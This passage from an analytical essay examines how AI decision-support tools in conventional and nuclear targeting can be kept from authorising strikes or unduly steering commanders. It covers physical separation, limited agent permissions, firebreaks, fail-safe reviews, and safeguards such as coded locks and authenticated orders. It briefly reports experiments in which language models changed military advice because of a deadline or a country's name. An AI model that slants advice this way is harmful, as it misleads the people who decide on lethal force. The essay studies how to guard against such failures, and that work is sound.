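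Anthropic's prohibition was stricter than US policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass its review. The department's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide which lawful weapons to use, and that an army can't depend on software whose supplier might withdraw it during a war. The June memorandum made this a general rule by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

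However, a supplier that prohibits a use in a contract doesn't gain the power to turn off a weapon in flight. The supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, but supplier clauses are a fragile safeguard for nuclear-linked targets because a company can change its terms and the department can buy from a competitor with looser ones.

The disputed clause would also have had a limited effect on counterforce missions. The court described Anthropic as prohibiting autonomous warfare, so an officer could apparently still have asked Claude which of 40 suspected launchers to attack first and then ordered the strike based on its advice.

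## Keeping decision-support tools from authorising strikes

An officer who asks a program which of 40 suspected launchers to attack first still has to order the strike. Designers can protect that last step by limiting the tool's authority, so that its output becomes an order only if a person makes it one. They can also limit its influence, so that the person has other grounds for the decision. Armed forces have decades of experience with limits on authority, and engineers can test them. Limits on influence are harder to design and test, but the Patriot crew needed them in 2003, when it shot down the Tornado despite holding all the authority.

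### What armed forces say the tools do in 2026

American commanders have published the most about their tools. In March 2026, Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast amounts of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). This description could cover data on maintenance as well as targets.

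US Space Command oversees the sensors that warn of missile attacks. These sensors detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, or about 16 a day, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026). General Whiting, who leads the command, told the Senate that it had improved its AI for combining data and was experimenting in exercises with the Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used to speed up targeting in the war with Iran. He presented AI as a way to combine data and make decisions faster, and didn't give it the job of judging whether a launch is an attack.

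Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a more ambitious tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. The Northrop software could mistakenly discard a real missile. The planned tool could also connect unrelated events and report a threat that doesn't exist, an error that is harder for an operator to check.

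Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department is making progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems (NC3), but its focus is on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is compatible with Correll's statement if his command mostly uses AI to sort information. It also suggests that the tools most likely to affect a counterforce strike soon are those for conventional war. These tools are spreading, and NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

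The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* has a more alarmed tone. It covers "left of launch" operations, which are cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes meant to stop an opponent's missiles before they take off. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has said such attacks will be a core part of it. The magazine also found job advertisements for AI specialists at Strategic Command and at a planning centre for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The advertisements suggest what contractors hope to build, but they are only weak evidence of what officers use now.

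The same article reports that Rhombus Power's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent success rate covers predictions of every kind. It would be alarming in a tool that predicts nuclear launches, but the software's rate for launches could be better or much worse. The company told Politico that it had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases wasn't nuclear preparation. If so, this kind of software can help prevent a strike, even though it could also prompt one.

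### Coded locks, the two-person rule and authenticated orders

Nuclear-armed states worried about unauthorised launches long before AI. Their older safeguards against thieves, rogue officers and forged messages also work against software.

A coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, which Americans call a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The weapon's guards normally receive the code only with an order. The lock also limits the number of attempts. With a six-digit code and five attempts, someone who guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success.

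The two-person rule forbids anyone from working alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a missile from a silo, two officers have to turn keys or switches that one person couldn't operate alone. The rule works well against a traitor but less well against a shared mistake, because two officers who trust the same false report may both act on it in good faith.

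An authenticated order contains a code that the crew compares with sealed codes in its own safe. If they match, the order came from someone who holds the right codes. An eight-character code drawn from an alphabet of 32 has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, so nobody can realistically forge an order by guessing. But authentication only establishes who sent the order, so an order from a president who believes a false warning will pass every check.

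These safeguards rely on people being near the weapon. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), the earlier article that Scharre and Depp revisited in 2026, points out that the American B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew. A general said in 2016 that it would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but this isn't official policy. The article recommends that the United States rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed aircraft or submarine that can return to base. In 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it.

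Conventional weapons generally have no coded locks, and a single pilot or battery commander may be able to fire them. Orders to fire may also travel over the same network as the target data. In 2021, a US commission on AI predicted, in a passage Kimball quotes, that the chain from sensor to weapon would become a web that sends information to both "human operators and machines". If one of those machines is a drone's flight computer, a recommendation could lead to an attack without anyone deciding to attack.

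### How to leave a tool without a path to an order

The surest method is physical separation. Sensor data can enter the tool's network through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The tool's results go to a screen, and no cable connects its computers to the equipment that transmits orders. Kimball proposes this kind of separation between launch authority and the AI used in nuclear early warning and launch systems.

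Separation can fail if a technician connects the wrong cable, so the tool should also have no password, key or code that the order system would accept. A message from the tool would then arrive without authentication, and the crew would reject it. If the tool crashes or loses its data, the order system must never treat that as approval or start a countdown, as Perimeter could when it lost a link.

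A person should also write the order from scratch. Otherwise the tool could fill in the target, weapon and time, and the officer would only have to press a button. It is better for one officer to enter the target from the document the commander approved, and for a second officer to check the entry against that document. This takes a few minutes and also catches typing errors.

Software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to keep decision-support tools from authorising strikes. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, notes that governments are building agents into core functions. An agent without access to the order system might still edit a target list or send a message to a staff officer, who might assume that it came from the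 commander. Officers should therefore accept changes to a target only from a person they can identify, and the agent should have permission to read the target list but not to change it.

Engineers can check all of this by tracing every outgoing connection and by sending a fake order from the tool's computer to see whether the receiving crew rejects it. These checks are useful because they don't depend on knowing how the AI reaches its conclusions, which nobody fully understands.

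### Limiting how much a tool influences the decision

A tool's wording can push people towards a conclusion. The War on the Rocks article describes hypothetical software that detects signs of a crew fuelling a missile. The software could report "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a guess about the crew's intentions. An analyst who reads "fueling" is more likely to look for an explanation, such as an exercise, than one who reads "preparing to launch". A tool should therefore report what it observed, link each statement to the image or signal behind it, and keep any interpretation separate. When the chatbot's guess about a Chinese ship became a formal intelligence report, it was no longer kept separate from what had been observed.

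Showing uncertainty is useful only if the numbers are right. The Air Force's target-recognition program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time. A display should instead give the error rate from tests under similar conditions, and should state clearly when no such tests exist, as will mostly be the case for nuclear warning. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there are fortunately few data on failures of early-warning systems, so developers have to simulate them. Software can learn what a missile looks like from the thousands of ordinary launches each year, but not how to recognise a nuclear attack or a new kind of false alarm.

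Separate human analysis means that an analyst examines the original evidence and writes down a judgment before seeing the tool's answer. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 200,000 trucks, software that mislabelled one truck in a thousand flagged about 99 launchers and 200 trucks. An analyst who works alone and correctly sorts 90 per cent of each kind would keep about 109 of these reports, of which 82 per cent are real launchers. If the same analyst sees the label "launcher" first and accepts it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, about 204 reports remain and only 46 per cent are real, so most of the benefit of the analyst's check is lost.

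Separate analysis requires enough people to do it. The 20 people who used Maven to do the work of more than 2,000 can't re-examine everything the software flags. An army that adopts such a tool to save staff has largely given up this safeguard, even if its rules still require separate analysis.

Some warning data should also reach officers without passing through the tool. A simple display of the radar and infrared readings would let them check the AI's account against the sensor data and give them something to work with if the AI failed. The War on the Rocks article asks whether the United States should go further and require two independent AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms. That would help against some faults, though not against corrupted data that both systems receive. A raw display doesn't depend on either system's software, but it helps only if officers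 practise reading it.

The list of options needs limits as well. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written menus that leave out more creative solutions. In the survey about a war with Iran, adding a larger nuclear strike to the menu made the smaller one more popular. A staff could reduce this effect by having a person write at least one option without the tool, and by always including the option of waiting. A line at the bottom of the screen that reads "take no action" won't persuade anyone, so the proposal to wait has to include an estimate of what would be lost in ten more minutes and what might be learned.

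Finally, the system should keep records of the data it received, the software version, what it displayed, who saw it and why they agreed or disagreed. Records won't stop a mistaken strike while it is happening, but investigators can use them afterwards to find faults and assign responsibility. Supervisors can also use them before a disaster to find out that an officer isn't really checking recommendations, for example if the officer has approved 400 in a row at eight seconds each.

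### One report from sensor to commander

In this invented example, two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one is hunting the launchers that fire conventional missiles at its air bases. One of its radar satellites passes over a forest road, and software flags a long vehicle. The procedure in the example combines ordinary targeting practice with the limits described above, and isn't any country's rulebook.

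Armed forces commonly keep a no-strike list of places they may not attack, such as hospitals, and a restricted-target list of lawful targets that need special precautions or higher approval. A state could put nuclear-linked targets on the restricted-target list using only its own intelligence, so its rival wouldn't have to reveal anything. It could list a warning radar by its coordinates, but a mobile launcher's coordinates soon go out of date. Even if the list covered everything within 50 km of a garrison, a launcher driving straight out at 40 km/h would leave that area in 75 minutes. The list should therefore also cover every type of launcher that can carry a nuclear missile, and any launcher that analysts can't classify.

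| Step | The tool may | People must | If the target is on the restricted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Direct sensors within the search area and flag a vehicle | Set the area and priorities beforehand | Not yet known |
| Report | Describe the vehicle, attach the images and give its tested error rate | Judge the images before reading the tool's label | Not yet known |
| Identify | Suggest what else the vehicle could be | Decide what it is and whether it could carry a nuclear missile | "Yes" or "don't know" takes the decision away from the local commander |
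| Prepare options | Estimate flight times and how long the vehicle will stay in reach | Write the options, including waiting | An expert on the rival's nuclear forces assesses how it might react |
| Decide | Answer questions | Choose an option and record the reasons | The defence secretary or president decides |
| Order | Do nothing | Write, compare and authenticate the order | The crew also needs a code from the higher authority |
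| Attack | Report changes at the target | Confirm shortly before release that the approval still applies | Any change of target goes back to the higher authority |
| Review | Supply its records | Examine the decision from outside the chain of command | Senior officials review every case |

The report should change as it moves through these steps. The software might report: "Eight-axle vehicle, about 20 metres long. In similar tests, two out of three such reports were false." After checking the images, an analyst might call it a probable launcher with an unknown missile. If 82 per cent of such vehicles are launchers, and 30 per cent of the launchers in that area carry nuclear missiles, the vehicle has an 18 per cent chance of being a truck, a 57 per cent chance of being a conventional launcher and a 25 per cent chance of being a nuclear one. A report that said only "mobile launcher found"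 would give the commander none of this information.

In this example, the unknown missile means the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president. The extra code gives a conventional strike some of the protection that nuclear weapons already have, because a local officer who ignores the list can't produce a valid order. The software that compares targets with the list should follow simple written rules, so that anyone can predict its output. A neural network trained on past approvals might learn that officials usually say yes.

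If analysts referred every case to the defence secretary and the search in the earlier example took place once a day, they would pass on 109 reports daily, about one every 13 minutes around the clock. No defence secretary could judge that many, and approval would become automatic. The default for restricted targets should therefore be to keep watching, and staff should refer only the few cases in which they can argue that an attack is worth the nuclear risk.

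The procedure also takes time, and the army may lose track of the launcher if it drives away while no drone is watching it. An army that wants to decide carefully whether to strike a launcher therefore needs sensors that can follow it, but such sensors also make a disarming strike easier.

### Fail-safe reviews and other proposals

In a 2021 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller sorted possible uses of AI in nuclear systems by risk. They considered decision-support tools relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but called for more research. They wanted states to avoid automated retaliation and favoured a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology matures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise describes benefits from using AI in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people still make the critical decisions.

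Hruby and Miller's ranking is still sensible, because a dead hand remains much more dangerous than a planning tool. But their description of decision support as "relatively low risk" now seems too optimistic. They wrote before language models that can draft a persuasive case for a strike became common, and before the experiments in which such models changed their advice because of a deadline or a country's name. They did recognise the danger of automation bias and the fact that some AI systems produce results nobody can explain.

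The Nuclear Threat Initiative has become more worried. In a 2026 article, it argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that people need it to keep pace. It wants every nuclear-armed state to hold AI-informed fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The reviews would have to cover intelligence analysis and targeting as well as launch systems.

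This is probably the most useful proposal for a single government, because the government can start without a treaty and without revealing anything to its rivals. Reviewers who follow the whole chain may find a connection that no single department knew about. The review would also bring together people who understand nuclear operations and people who understand AI. According to the article, few understand both.

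However, the article also warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume they can test the technology adequately. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2025 Arms Control Association article by the retired general Jack Shanahan, adds that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. Reviewers can therefore be fairly sure whether a tool can authorise a strike, because they can check what it is connected to, but much less sure how it influences the people who decide. A major update should also require its own review. If reviews take place every four years and developers update a model every three months, they will release and replace about 15 versions between reviews.

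The 2024 War on the Rocks article is most valuable for its questions about which actions count as critical to a president's decision, how much raw data people should see, and whether the human is there to catch malfunctions or to take part in the analysis. It gives few answers, but it expresses doubt that anyone can watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake. That counts against any design in which the officer only supervises. Two years later, Scharre and Depp see modest progress in China's agreement with the United States on human control, and write that much work remains.

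Kimball offers the most specific prohibitions. Besides physical separation, he proposes that states not use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans or new nuclear targets during a war. He also wants automated "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. A firebreak is safer than most automation because it can only block actions. But it could block a retaliation that leaders had ordered, so a state that fears a decapitation strike will be reluctant to install one.

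His ban on AI in nuclear targeting is stricter than anything the nuclear-armed states have promised. Planners would need a definition of AI-assisted software, since they have used computers to prepare nuclear war plans for decades. A workable rule might ban programs that choose or rank nuclear targets and permit those that calculate a flight path to a target people have already chosen. As written, the ban wouldn't cover a program that ranks the same launchers as targets for conventional missiles.

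The Arms Control Association also wants military officials to report regularly on their AI tools, and independent auditors to check that they follow best practice. Audits would be harder to obtain than reports, for the same reasons that governments refuse inspections. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The association is working on such safeguards with two partners, and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the aim as a "comprehensive menu of specific options". The project is right to seek specific measures, since officers can't train to follow a principle.

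### When there is too little time to check

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, raises the main objection to relying on limits on AI's authority. Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks AI could do more harm by speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe than by being given control of nuclear weapons. He also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term suggests that people may come to depend on AI for their entire understanding of events.

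AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reaches a similar view from a more optimistic premise. It predicts that no government will hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, but argues that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

The objection is correct for very short deadlines. If an analyst needs five minutes to examine the evidence separately, officers need three to look at the raw data, and leaders need five to compare the options, the checks take 13 minutes when done in turn. A president who has six minutes will have to skip more than half of that work. The tool's output then effectively determines the outcome, even though the tool has no codes and no connection to the order system. Doing the checks in parallel would help, but everyone would still be rushing.

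Supporters of longer decision times reply that states should remove the deadline instead of perfecting the software. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that AI in early warning could give leaders more time, but even instant processing can't give them more than the roughly 30 minutes a long-range missile is in flight. A state that can safely wait for the impact has hours or days to decide.

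This reply is right that longer decision times matter more than software rules, because nearly every limit on a tool's influence works better with more time. But time alone isn't enough. The officials who dealt with the false report about the Chinese ship had plenty and still checked only at the last moment. Longer decision times also depend on forces that can survive an attack. A state with a few dozen launchers and a rival that is getting better at finding them may feel unable to wait, so the states that most need more time may be the least able to take it. Until their forces are safer, they will need software rules as a second-best protection.

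Leaders warned of a nuclear attack can't choose when the missiles will land, but a commander who has found a launcher can often wait, and usually loses only an opportunity to strike it. The decision is harder if the launcher is firing conventional missiles at air bases. If it needs an hour to reload, waiting half an hour for better identification would probably let it fire at most one more missile. That missile may kill people, but in the forest-road example an immediate attack would have a one in four chance of destroying a nuclear weapon.
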